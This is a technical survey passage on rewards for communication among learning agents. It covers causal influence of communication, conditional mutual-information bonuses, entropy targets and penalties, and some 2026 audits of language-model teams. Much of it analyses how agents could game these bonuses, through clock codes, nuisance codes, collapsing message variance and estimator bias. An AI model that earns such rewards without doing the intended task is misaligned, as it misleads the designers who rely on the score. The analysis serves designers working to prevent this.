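Speaker consistency leaves out the listener, so Lowe and colleagues also calculated the causal influence of communication (CIC), in these steps:

1. Generate a game and fix what both agents see.
2. Feed the listener each possible symbol in turn, changing nothing else, and record its action probabilities.
3. Weight each symbol by the speaker's probability of sending it, and average the listener's action probabilities.
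4. Compute the mutual information between symbol and action from these probabilities.
5. Repeat for many games and average the results.

For example, a speaker might use four symbols equally often, and a listener might go left 90% of the time after two of them and 10% of the time after the other two. Averaged over symbols, the listener goes left half the time, so its action has 1 bit of entropy. After any given symbol, 0.47 bits remain. The influence is the difference, 0.53 bits. A listener that goes left 70% of the time whatever it hears has an influence of 0 bits.

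Unlike a correlation collected over many rounds, CIC is measured by intervening on the message. If both agents base their choices only on a coin flip they can both see, the speaker's messages will correlate with the listener's actions. But if an experimenter changes the message and not the coin, the listener's action stays the same.

Lowe and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 games of each size. In 89.3% of the 2×2 games, CIC was within 2% of its minimum, the value it takes when the message has no effect on the listener. That share rose to 97.9% in the 4×4 games and 99.9% in the 8×8 games, so the agents with the highest speaker consistency were those whose messages had the least effect on the listener.

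These scores need careful reading, because the minimum is not zero.

| Game | Symbols | ln(symbols) | Reported minimum | Reported average | Average above minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 |

The minimum equals the logarithm of the number of symbols in every case. Lowe and colleagues do not mention this pattern, which emerges from comparing their numbers. The algorithm printed in their paper would return 0 for messages with no effect, so the reported values seem to come from a slightly different calculation. Treating the symbols as equally likely and dividing by their probability one extra time would produce exactly this minimum.

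The 8×8 agents listened least, even though their raw average was the highest. The 2% margin also grows with the floor, from 0.028 nats in the smallest games to 0.046 in the largest. The 2×2 games averaged 0.022 nats above the floor, but some may have involved real listening. If the 89.3% of games near the floor contributed nothing, the remaining tenth would average about 0.2 nats above it. Even if the agents in those games were listening, it did not raise their reward.

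Lowe and colleagues calculated CIC using only the listener's next action, so a message that affects only what the listener does five steps later would score zero. For tasks with such delayed effects, they suggest sampling messages and following the listener for longer. They also advise against testing communication by switching off the channel in trained agents. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so performance can drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. Training new agents without a channel is a fairer comparison.

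### The same controls on language models

Researchers have recently applied these checks to teams of language models. A random symbol would be a strange input for such a model, so the usual substitute is a real message from a different problem. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) does this for models that pass each other internal vectors instead of text. It defines CIC as how much the receiver's predictions change when the right message is replaced with one of roughly the same length from another example.

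The audit adds a control for repetition in which the receiver generates a message for itself, through the same interface and with a matched computing budget. If the receiver does as well with its own message as with the sender's, the sender has supplied nothing that the receiver could not work out alone. Neither scrambling nor CIC can detect this, because a receiver may rely on a message even when it could have produced the content itself. The audit also found that similar overall performance can come from different communication mechanisms, so a team's accuracy does not show whether the sender supplied new information.

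A message can also influence a model merely by disturbing its input. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) measures how many more questions a model would get right if someone with the answer key could choose, for each question, between its answer with a helper's message and its answer without. As controls, the experimenters gave the model a message from another question or moved the answer options down by one place. The possible gain was about as large with these changes as with the real messages. A changed answer, even a corrected one, therefore isn't evidence that the model used the message's content.

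Substituting the content also misses some signals. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to exchange information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they said. Replacing their words would not change that signal.

Repetition may also do harm. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a message's value as how much it improves the receiver's next decision, given what the receiver can already see, minus the extra errors caused by having to process the message. On a test of finding relevant code, messages from a larger model raised a small model's accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775. On a tool-use test where the small model already scored 0.889 on its own, messages lowered its accuracy to 0.653, or 17 fewer correct decisions out of 72.

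The receiver's knowledge does not explain the whole difference. When the sender was the same small model as the receiver, the results reversed, with accuracy falling to 0.565 on the code test and rising by two decisions out of 72 on the tool test. A message's wording or length seems to matter too, not only its novelty. These models received no bonus for sending messages, so the results show how much uninformative messages can reduce accuracy, but not how a bonus would produce them.

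### Influence and obedience

If agents can earn a reward for speaker consistency too easily, a designer might reward CIC instead. Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that CIC highlights order-following. He argues that positive listening should include the ability to assess, reject or reinterpret a message, which a direct link from message to action does not capture.

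The objection is strongest when the listener receives the bonus. Suppose the correct action is left or right with equal probability. The listener's own sensor is correct 90% of the time, the speaker is correct 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the sensor is correct 86% of the time, so a sensible listener always follows its sensor and has a CIC of 0. An obedient listener, which always follows the speaker, is correct only 60% of the time, but the speaker has 0.98 bits of influence on its actions, even after conditioning on the sensor reading. If a correct action earns a reward of 1, the obedient listener earns more on average than the sensible one once the bonus exceeds about 0.31 per bit.

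Peters slightly overstates the case about measurement. CIC averages over many games, so if a listener follows good messages in some games and rejects poor ones in others, CIC still counts the messages it follows. But CIC can't distinguish a wise refusal from inattention, since both leave the action unchanged. Peters plans a new measure of listening to address this but has not yet proposed a formula. Lowe and colleagues recommend CIC as one check among several and warn that such measures may be exploitable.

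### Paying only for what the listener lacks

The most direct remedy for repetition is to pay for I(M;A|S), where S is everything the listener knows before the message arrives. In practice a designer can train two predictors and pay the difference between their log-probabilities:

bonus = log q(a|m,s) − log q(a|s).

The predictor q(a|s) sets the baseline using only the listener's view. If both agents can see the coin, q(a|s) already predicts the action, so the message adds no reward.

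The payment also adjusts to partial knowledge. If the listener sees the coin through fog and reads it correctly 90% of the time, it has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, and an accurate message earns exactly that. The baseline has to be good, however. If it gives the action a probability of 0.6 when the coin makes it certain, a redundant message earns log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits, for exploiting the baseline's ignorance. (Estimates from small samples have a further bias even when no network is involved.)

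Some recent methods do not condition on the listener's own observation. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* maximises the mutual information I(A;M) between the listener's actions and the messages it receives. Its predictor takes those messages and placeholder actions as input, but not the listener's observation. The messages carry encoded observations. When two agents see the same thing, a message describing it can predict the listener's action just as well as a message about something the listener cannot see, and the formula rewards both. The paper does not report this failure, but the formula allows it.

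*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, by Strouse and colleagues in 2018, is an early case of the conditional approach. It adds a reward of β I(A;G|S), where A is the action of an agent named Alice, which serves as the message, G is the goal, and S is her position. Alice knows which of two goals is worth a reward, and another agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. The added reward is calculated at each step by comparing her action probabilities with those of an imaginary Alice who does not know the goal. If she would go up from some square whichever goal is correct, going up earns nothing. If she would go left for one goal and right for the other, either move earns 1 bit.

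The experiments used a 5×5 grid with the goals in the top corners. With β = 0.025, Alice revealed the goal with her first move by heading left or right. With β = −0.025, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning. Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to watch her. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it than when she shared it. An Alice with no information term gave results in between, closer to sharing, so the bonus for sharing helped less than the penalty hurt. The researchers trained five Alices of each kind and kept the best of ten Bobs for each.

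The information term can also lead Alice to take longer to reach her goal. In a game with keys and doors, she could take a key that opened only the correct door, which revealed her goal, or walk further to a master key. When β was −0.25, she learned to take the longer route in about half the training runs. Bob then reached the door first or tied much less than half the time, compared with nearly always without the hiding term. Training Alice didn't require a model of Bob, which saves computation but also means that her training doesn't check whether he understands her.

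### Conditioning on the wrong view

Conditional mutual information stops rewarding repetition only if S, the variable it conditions on, is the listener's view. Conditioning on the speaker's view instead gives useful messages a score of zero. The rows below show both cases for the coin example, with scores in bits. In each row, the speaker's message reports the coin it sees.

| Who sees the coin | Action A | I(M;A) | Given the listener's view | Given the speaker's view |
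|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | Speaker copies the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the speaker | Speaker copies the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each agent sees a different coin | Listener says whether the coins match | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When only the speaker sees the coin, its message gives the listener new information and should earn 1 bit. But if the speaker always reports the coin truthfully, the coin determines the message, so H(M|coin) = 0. Mutual information conditioned on the coin cannot exceed this entropy, so the speaker would score zero. The same holds for any speaker whose message is a fixed function of what it has seen, however much the listener learned.

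In the last row, as with the truthful announcements under changing payoffs, the pooled score is zero, and conditioning on the listener's coin recovers the full bit.

Rewarding information between messages and actions given the speaker's observation would encourage noise. The speaker could earn this reward only by randomizing its messages for the same observation, then letting its action follow the message. CIC as printed comes close to this mistake because it weights each symbol by the speaker's probability of sending it given the speaker's own observation. If that probability is 1 for one symbol, CIC is 0 even for a listener that would respond to all the other symbols. Weighting symbols by how likely they are from the listener's point of view solves the problem. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions* avoids the error by conditioning on Alice's position but not on the goal, which only she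 knows.

### What the designer must know about the listener

With the conditional bonus, the difficulty is in choosing S. The designer has to know what the listener sees, what it remembers and what other messages it has received. If S omits some of this information, the speaker is again rewarded for repeating it, and if S includes something the listener doesn't know, the speaker isn't rewarded for reporting it.

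An information bonus can easily leave out what the listener remembers. Alice's bonus takes account of her current position but not of the moves Bob has already seen. Bob's network keeps track of those moves, so he knows the goal once her first move reveals it. Every later move that depends on the goal still earns the bonus. When trained in the grid experiments, Alice did keep signalling with each later move, though this did not reduce her task reward. With the discount factor of 0.8 used there, signalling one bit per step forever is worth 5 bits. At the bonus weight of β = 0.025, that adds only 0.125, far less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A much larger weight could make wandering about and signalling more rewarding than going to the goal. If S included the history of Alice's moves, all her signals together could earn no more than the one bit contained in the choice between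 two goals.

The other common omission is the messages sent by other speakers. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* conditions on these too. One of its tests has three sensors in a row. A target appears at random, half the time between sensors 2 and 3, and sensor 1 should switch off when the target is there. Sensor 1 needs one bit to know when to do this. With a moderate penalty on message entropy, only sensor 3 sends that bit. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, sensors 2 and 3 both send messages to sensor 1, which the paper calls redundant.

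Rewarding exact conditional mutual information should discourage a second sender from repeating the first sender's message. One sender alone receives a reward of 1 bit. If two senders send the same information, neither message adds anything to the other, so both receive 0. But the training loss omits the entropy term, H(listener's action | its history and the other messages), and this matters because that term changes when the other senders communicate. The remaining term, the average log-probability, is at its maximum of 0 with either one perfect message or two.

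The second message is therefore consistent with what the training loss rewards. But the task reward also trains the message encoder and may have produced part of the duplication, so the message doesn't clearly prove an exploit. The paper warns of a different problem with its information term, in which an encoder trained without an entropy penalty could "cheat" by giving every history its own region of the message space. In a task where two agents search separate rooms, agents trained with the full method learned to send nothing.

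The sensor method needs every agent's history during training, which a simulator can provide. Alice's bonus assumes that Bob sees both her positions and her actions. If Bob can see only her positions, the paper offers I(S;G) as a substitute, but the designer then has to count how often she visits each position under each goal. Neither score makes sense unless the designer knows what Bob can see.

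With language models, the listener's knowledge is harder to write down. *Consilience* (2026), a method for controlling discussions between models, estimates repetition by combining word overlap with a language model's judgement of whether a message repeats public information, since a paraphrase can share few words with the original. Neither part measures what the listener could have inferred for itself. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter design, which keeps an explicit record for each listener and gives no reward for a statement the listener already holds.

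Even a correct S describes only what an ideal listener could learn. Strouse and colleagues note that Bob might lack the computing power to decode everything Alice's behaviour reveals, so their scores are at best upper limits on how well he can do. Xie and colleagues prove that a message can contain all the information needed for the right action and a limited receiver can still err almost half the time, even though the same receiver makes no errors with the raw context.

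A message can tell the listener something new and still be useless for the task. For example, a speaker could toss a private coin to choose between two equally good actions, announce the result and then act on it. The listener could not have predicted the action, so the message earns 1 bit given S, but the task may not depend on which action the speaker chose. *Task-oriented Communication Design in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a formulation that replaces the action with the expected return, so the sender maximizes the information its message gives about that return, given what the receiver observes. The announced coin toss earns nothing under this score if both actions lead to the same return. However, the designer now needs a good estimate of the return, as well as knowledge of what the listener observes.

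## Gaming the message-entropy terms, and the regularizers that answer it

A bonus that conditions on the listener's view works only if the designer knows what the listener can see. The signalling bonus of Eccles and colleagues avoids that requirement because it leaves the listener out altogether. It rewards mutual information between the speaker's message and the speaker's own history X:

I(M;X) = H(M) − H(M|X).

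A speaker earns the maximum only if it uses all its symbols equally often overall and its history determines which symbol it sends at each moment. With five symbols, the maximum is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Neither entropy term involves the task, so a speaker can optimize both without telling the listener anything useful.

### Clock codes and nuisance codes

A speaker with a memory can game the message-entropy terms by repeatedly sending symbols 1 to 5 in order. In an episode of 500 steps, each symbol appears 100 times, so H(M) is 1.609 nats. The step number determines the symbol, so H(M|X) is zero. The speaker therefore earns the full bonus, even though a listener that can also count could have predicted every message.

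This clock code can earn more than a useful one. In Treasure Hunt, a game from Eccles and colleagues, the treasure lies in one of four tunnels and the speaker has five symbols. A speaker that names the right tunnel, using a different symbol for each, earns ln 4 (1.386 nats) if all four are equally common. The clock code earns 0.223 nats more.

A clock speaker, which chooses its symbol by the time step alone, earns the entropy bonus because the method averages the speaker's message probabilities over every step of every episode before computing H(M). A designer could instead average separately for each step. A clock speaker sends the same symbol at step 7 of every episode, for example, so the entropy and the bonus at that step would be zero. This amounts to conditioning on the time, which the listener usually knows. Eccles and colleagues do not propose this change, and it would make the estimate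 noisier because each average would use only one step per episode.

A nuisance code, in which the speaker reports something varied but irrelevant, would survive that change. In the digit task, the speaker could report the slant of the handwriting. In Treasure Hunt, it could divide its own corridor into five stretches and report which one it was in. Both codes follow from the formula, but Eccles and colleagues do not report finding either in their agents.

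### Why raw mutual information trained badly

Eccles and colleagues first tried mutual information itself as a training loss and got poor solutions. They offer two possible reasons, both concerning the noise-free policies that maximise mutual information.

One problem is that the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a symbol's probability approaches zero. If a speaker has two symbols and sends the rarer one with probability p, the entropy changes with p at a rate of ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 9.2 at p = 0.0001. But these networks output scores, called logits, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. Measured against the gap between the two logits, the slope is only 0.046 at p = 0.01 and 0.0009 at p = 0.0001. For these networks, the problem may therefore be that a speaker that has become certain barely changes.

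The other reason is that a speaker cannot move gradually from one low-noise policy to another without becoming noisier on the way. Villanger and Bojesen (2023) spell out this argument in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*. Suppose a speaker sends symbol 1 in two different situations and would do better to send symbol 2 in one of them. Learning changes probabilities gradually, so at some point the old favourite and the new one must be equally likely. The entropy at that point is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A loss that pushes the entropy towards zero works against the change, so the speaker can stay stuck with one symbol for both situations.

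Eccles and colleagues therefore stopped driving the conditional entropy to zero and gave it a target, typically about half the maximum possible entropy. With five symbols, half the maximum is 0.805 nats, just above the 0.693 nats (ln 2) that a speaker must reach to change its most likely symbol. With four symbols it is exactly ln 2, and with two or three it is lower, so the rule of thumb would not remove the obstacle for very small alphabets.

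They present all this as a hypothesis, and one detail fits poorly with it. They say that results depended little on the target, and in Treasure Hunt they tried 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. A target of 0.4 leaves the policies disconnected, and a target of 1.6 is nearly the entropy of pure babbling. If performance was similar across that range, the connectedness of the policies cannot explain much of the improvement. They do not give separate results for each target.

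### The target-entropy score with five symbols

The score, which is the negative of the loss, is

λ H(M) − average of (H(M|x) − H_target)²,

where x is one particular history and λ is a weight. The squared term applies to each history separately. A speaker can't satisfy it by being certain half the time and random the other half, even though its average entropy would be on target.

The table gives the score for a target of 0.805 nats. Its useful codes are for a speaker with five equally common things worth reporting.

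| Speaker | H(M) | H(M\|x) | I(M;X) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.648 |
| Babbling, all symbols equally likely | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609λ − 0.648 |
| Clock, nuisance or useful code without noise | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609λ − 0.648 |
| Clock, nuisance or useful code with noise on target | 1.609 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 1.609λ |

The constant speaker falls 0.805 short of the target and has no message entropy to offset the penalty, so it scores −0.805², or −0.648. Babbling overshoots the target by the same amount. A code reaches the top score if, for example, the speaker sends the right symbol 79% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other four.

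The loss thus excludes babbling and constant messages, but it gives a noisy clock code the same score as a noisy treasure report. It also gives a perfect noise-free code the same score as babbling, because both are equally far from the target. A lower target breaks this tie. In the digit task, with 20 messages and a target of 1.0 nat, the squared term is 3.98 for a babbling speaker and 1.00 for a noise-free one.

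The entropy target also unintentionally helps the digit code. Under raw mutual information, the slant code scores one bit (0.693 nats) higher than the digit code. With the target, the digit speaker can use two interchangeable messages for each digit, which raises H(M) to its maximum of 2.996 nats and gives a conditional entropy of 0.693 without making any digit harder to read. The digit code then scores only 0.094 less than the best slant code, a gap of (1.0 − 0.693)². Such synonyms may also explain how the speakers could meet most of the entropy target and still support nearly perfect answers.

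The position of λ also matters, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The formula puts λ on H(M), as above, but the pseudocode puts it on the squared term, as Villanger and Bojesen do. The experiments used λ = 3. With the formula's version, uniform babbling is the best a speaker can do without using its history. With the pseudocode's version, a speaker can do better by sending one symbol about 72% of the time, whatever it has seen. This raises the five-symbol score from −0.33 to 0.89, out of a possible 1.61, which is more than half of the possible improvement over babbling, although the messages still carry no information. The speaker could raise the score further by letting the favoured symbol depend on its history.

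### Rewarding the listener for responding

Eccles and colleagues add a second loss for the listener, which rewards it for the difference between its action probabilities given its full history and its probabilities given the same history without messages. To estimate the second set, they run the listener's own network with zeros in place of the messages and train that output to predict the normal one.

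Measuring the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence would give a version of CIC that covers all earlier messages, not only the latest. For training, they instead use the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which they found more stable. If a listener goes left 90% of the time after a certain message and 50% of the time without messages, the bonus is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. In a separate test, removing only the latest message brought no improvement over agents without the speaker's bonus.

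This loss doesn't require the listener's response to be sensible. A listener that receives random symbols can earn the bonus by going left after one and right after another. Eccles and colleagues consider the problem worse here than for signalling, because most ways of making actions depend on messages harm performance. They hope that a responsive listener gives the speaker an incentive to send meaningful messages.

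In the digit task, a listener loses almost no reward by responding arbitrarily to messages. If it sees a 4 and knows nothing about the other digit, the ten possible sums, 4 to 13, are all about equally likely, so it is right about 10% of the time whichever one the message leads it to name. In Treasure Hunt, by contrast, following a meaningless message means walking down the wrong tunnel.

### Digit sums and Treasure Hunt

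The table shows the effect of the losses, with 50 runs for each setting. A run in the digit task counted as good if it ended with an average reward above 0.2, where 0.1 is possible without communication. A run in Treasure Hunt counted as good if it ended with a reward above 13, the highest final reward in 50 runs without a communication channel.

| Bonus | Digit sums, good runs | Reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt, good runs | Reward in good runs | Reward in all runs |
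|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 14.67 | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.69 | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 14.95 | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.41 | 15.14 |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel during training. For the listener, they computed the reward it could get by interpreting the current speaker's messages perfectly, minus the best reward possible without messages. For the speaker, they compared the reward from the best messages for the current listener with the reward from random ones. Without a bonus, both gains stayed low throughout. The signalling bonus raised the listener's potential gain first and then the speaker's, while the listening bonus raised them in the opposite order. This is good evidence that, as intended, a bonus to one agent gives the other something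 to learn from.

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues with weights from 0.01 to 10 and got no good digit runs, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failure. The reward brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt either. It has a degenerate solution in which the speaker always sends the symbol the listener reacts to most.

In Treasure Hunt, the speaker moves along a corridor where it can see the treasure but can't reach it. The listener can reach the treasure but has to search the tunnels for it, and both agents earn 1 each time the listener gets there. The signalling bonus tripled the share of good runs but left the reward within them essentially unchanged, at 14.69 against 14.67. So the bonus made agents more likely to start communicating but didn't improve the code they learned. Only the two bonuses together clearly raised the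 reward within good runs.

Many good runs stopped at a local optimum in which the speaker reported on a single tunnel and left the listener to search the others. In the median run with both bonuses, for example, the speaker went to the rightmost tunnel and signalled for the rest of the episode whether the treasure was there. When it sent its "yes" symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. When it sent another of its five symbols, the treasure was almost equally likely to be in any of the four tunnels.

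Based on the published frequencies, one message carried roughly 0.19 nats about the treasure's location if the speaker used its symbols equally often, which the bonus encourages. The bonus is highest when a message carries about 0.8 nats about the speaker's history. Some of the difference could have been useful information, such as whether the speaker had reached a tunnel yet, but the bonus would be the same if none of it was useful.

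The same estimate is lower for the best run, about 0.12 nats, although that pair earned more reward. Its speaker seemed to use a more complicated code to report on several tunnels. The listener has a memory and receives a message at every step, so it may have combined many weak messages, and an estimate based on single messages would not measure that.

To check that the listeners in these two runs were using the messages, Eccles and colleagues replaced every message after the first 100 steps with the symbol most strongly linked to one tunnel. They then timed the listener's arrival near the bottom of that tunnel, just before the treasure would come into view. The average time fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1 in the median run, and from 85.4 to 41.3 in the best run. The listeners were clearly acting on the symbols, so the scores in these runs did not come from unused messages. However, the test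 covers only two successful runs, so it doesn't show what the speakers were sending in the 16% of signalling runs that did not succeed, where a clock or nuisance code would be most likely.

### What other researchers found with signalling losses

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, tried both biases in new games. In one, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one, and the biases raised the average reward from 0.174 to 0.729, where 1 is perfect. In another, each agent had to name what was in a photograph that only its partner could see, and the reward rose only from 0.099 to 0.142, close to guessing. Lin and colleagues add that the biases need a lot of tuning for each task. They used the biases as a baseline for a rival method, which is some reason for caution about the size of the gap.

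Lin and colleagues' own method does not use entropy terms. It uses an autoencoder, which trains each speaker to produce messages from which a second network, the decoder, can reconstruct the speaker's view. The rewards were 0.984 with the doors and 0.348 with the photographs. But a reconstruction loss also encourages speakers to include irrelevant detail, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately, so the method may fail where a speaker has to be selective.

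That may not matter if the vocabulary is large enough. In the door game, each message had ten binary symbols, which allowed 1,024 messages, enough to encode both the door and the clutter around it. Also training the messages on the task reward made performance worse in two of the three games.

Villanger and Bojesen found the opposite with discrete messages. In their game Sequence Guess, a guesser has to find a three-letter sequence drawn from three possible letters. The speaker knows the answer, the latest guess and the turn number. Some speakers learned their messages only from the signalling loss, some only from the task reward, and some from both.

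| Messages | Task reward only | Signalling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete symbols | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.782 |
| Real numbers | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.897 |

(These are average best scores over 30 runs, without letting the guesser's error signal flow back into the speaker. A perfect score is 1, and guessing without messages gives about 0.11.)

The signalling-only speakers are the closest this literature comes to testing the bonus without a task reward to correct it. They could have used a clock code, since the turn number was one of their inputs, or repeated the guess back to the guesser. Either strategy alone would have kept the score near 0.11. They scored 0.551, so much of what they sent was useful, though less than when the task reward alone trained the messages. Villanger and Bojesen think the task reward helps a speaker choose what matters when there are more situations than messages.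 That fits the result, but they did not examine the codes to see what the weaker speakers were reporting.

For real-valued messages, they replace the entropy terms with a repulsion loss, which penalises any two messages in a batch that are closer than a set distance on a circular scale. This spreads the messages out without estimating entropy. But it has no counterpart to H(M|x) and leaves the amount of noise to the message policy. If the loss is computed on the messages as sent, noise included, a speaker that picks points on the circle at random would spread them just as well as one with a code.

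Lo and colleagues show that a reward for variety, regardless of content, can help agents choose a channel before the hints sent through it mean anything. In a larger version of their phone-booth maze, one working booth is perfect and another, closer to the speaker, loses half of the hints. Agents with a flat reward for being in a booth kept going to the closer one, while agents with the mutual-information reward went to the perfect one. With the speaker's seven actions weighted equally, the mutual-information reward is about 0.45 bits per step in the noisy booth and 1.15 in the perfect one.

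Researchers still disagree about whether agents need such losses at all. *AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) calls signalling and listening biases over-engineering and claims that agents communicate without them if they have a suitable system of symbols. The symbols come from an autoencoder that maps observations to codebook entries. Since autoencoders normally learn to preserve information about their input, using one looks more like a different signalling bias than the absence of one.

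### Charging for message entropy instead

A designer can also reverse the sign of the entropy term, penalizing the speaker for varied messages. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* does this in a method called NDQ. Because NDQ's main information term conditions on what the listener already knows, it doesn't reward irrelevant detail, or a clock code if the listener can count timesteps.

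But the information term doesn't penalize irrelevant detail either. NDQ's messages are short lists of real numbers. If the encoder network gives each history its own region of that space, the listener can recover everything the speaker has seen, including whatever helps to predict the action, so the information term is at its maximum. Useful and useless messages then look equally distinctive, so the designer cannot tell which to drop. The NDQ paper does not report an encoder that did this.

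The paper responds by subtracting β H(M), a penalty on message entropy with weight β. This creates a new loophole. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each message, then adds random noise with that variance to the mean. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. For a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, it is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is 1.42 nats at σ = 1, −0.88 at σ = 0.1 and −3.19 at σ = 0.01. Every tenfold cut in σ therefore lowers the penalty by 2.3β, without limit. Less noise also makes the messages easier to tell apart, so the encoder would reduce its penalty while revealing more. The paper notes that direct minimisation can make the variances collapse to zero, but treats this as a numerical problem.

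NDQ prevents the collapse by fixing every variance at 1. This makes the noise entropy H(M|X) constant, so minimising H(M) is equivalent to minimising H(M) − H(M|X), the same quantity that Eccles and colleagues reward their speakers for increasing.

The two methods can give message entropy opposite signs because they use it for different purposes. Eccles and colleagues need a speaker to say something before any listener attends to it, and rely on the task reward to make it relevant. NDQ already has a term for relevance and penalizes everything else in the message. For example, an alarm that sounds 1% of the time has a message entropy of only about 0.06 nats, so the signalling bonus encourages the speaker to use its symbols more evenly. Under NDQ the same speaker incurs almost no penalty, because it is almost always silent.

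In practice, NDQ replaces the exact penalty with an upper bound, half the squared distance between a message's mean and zero. Messages that do not help the listener therefore drift towards zero, and after training the designer can drop any number whose mean is below a threshold. In a test called Hallway, two agents had to reach a goal at the same moment. They moved silently until one stood next to the goal. That agent then repeated a signal with a mean of 5.24, which has a penalty of 13.7β, until the other signalled that it was also in place. The pair still won every episode when 80% of the message content was dropped, whereas agents without messages lost about half.

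### Too strong a penalty

If β is too large, the agents stop communicating. In the sensor test, sensor 1 gets the one bit it needs at β = 10⁻³. At β = 1, the means of all messages fall below the threshold, so no messages are sent.

The formula explains why β = 1 is already too large. The paper assumes that the right action depends on the agents' histories and not on the noise in the message. Under that assumption, a message cannot carry more information about the right action than about the history it came from. Once β reaches 1, the reward for information about the action therefore cannot exceed the penalty for information about the history. Only the task reward could still keep messages informative, and in this test it did not.

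Losing this bit lowers the team's reward. Each scan subtracts 5, and two sensors must scan a target together to earn 30 for the first target, which is only sometimes present, or 20 for the second, which always is. With communication, the team earns a net 20 when the first target is present and 10 when it is not, or 15 on average. If sensor 1 is never told whether the first target is present, it wastes a scan half the time, and the average falls to 12.5. This matches the result for QMIX, which trains agents as a team but gives them no messages.

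A penalty that is too weak leaves redundant messages. At β = 10⁻⁵, for example, the two sensors both reported the same target. Yet *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* uses the same value in all six of its battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. Dropping 80% of the messages in those scenarios made no significant difference to the results, but dropping all of them cut the win rates sharply.

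Lowe and colleagues' warning about switching off a channel in trained agents matters less here than usual, because NDQ replaces dropped messages with zeros and its training already pushes useless messages towards zero. The results do suggest that a weak penalty followed by pruning is safer than a strong penalty during training. A designer can restore pruned messages if the win rate falls, but can't restore messages that the encoder has been trained not to send.

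## Exploiting errors in the mutual-information estimate

Nearly all the exploits described so far would work even if the designer could calculate the bonus exactly. In practice, the designer estimates it from a batch of recorded rounds, and the estimate can rise while the true mutual information stays at zero. A speaker could then earn the bonus with messages unrelated to anything.

### Patterns that come from chance

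Suppose an agent picks one of ten symbols at random and then, independently, one of ten actions. Over 100 rounds, each of the 100 possible pairs comes up once on average, but about 37 of them never come up and a few come up three or four times. The plug-in estimate of mutual information counts this chance variation as dependence between symbols and actions.

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, works out the size of the error. With N independent samples of a variable that has m possible values, the plug-in entropy falls short of the true entropy by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats. Mutual information equals H(M) + H(A) − H(M,A), where the last term is the entropy of the pair. The pair has the most possible values and so the largest shortfall, and subtracting it pushes the estimate up. If messages and actions are independent and take |M| and |A| values, the error is

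[(|M||A| − 1) − (|M| − 1) − (|A| − 1)] / (2N) = (|M| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2N).

(The printed paper has one sign wrong in this expression, but its entropy formula gives the version above.)

For ten messages and ten actions, the bias is 81/(2N), or about 0.04 nats at 1,000 samples and 0.4 at 100. The estimate for 100 samples is rough because the approximation needs far more samples than possible message-action pairs. A separate formula in the same paper, for sparse data with equally likely values, gives about 0.48 nats. With ten actions, the mutual information can be at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

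For a real code, the estimate errs in the opposite direction. If each of the ten symbols goes with its own action, only ten pairs occur, and the estimate from 100 samples is about 0.05 nats too low. Paninski uses such cases to correct a common claim that plug-in estimates of mutual information are always biased upwards. The perfect code still scores 2.26 nats, compared with 0.48 for the random agent, so with a small vocabulary the error alone would not make babbling the better policy.

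The plug-in estimate of mutual information varies little from batch to batch even when its average is far from the true value, so repeating the measurement does not expose the error. For the same reason, Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

### How a policy can enlarge the error

One way to exploit the error is to use more symbols. With 1,000 rounds and ten actions, going from 10 random symbols to 100 raises the first-order error from 0.04 to 0.45 nats.

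This incentive would appear in the rewards for single rounds. Suppose the reward for each round is log p̂(a|m) − log p̂(a), where p̂ is the observed frequency in the batch. A symbol that occurs only once has a p̂(a|m) of 1, because only one action followed it. If the ten actions are equally common, the reward for that round is 2.3 nats, the same as for a perfect code. The reward for a familiar symbol with no relation to the action is about zero. So the agent gets the full reward for any symbol it has not used before.

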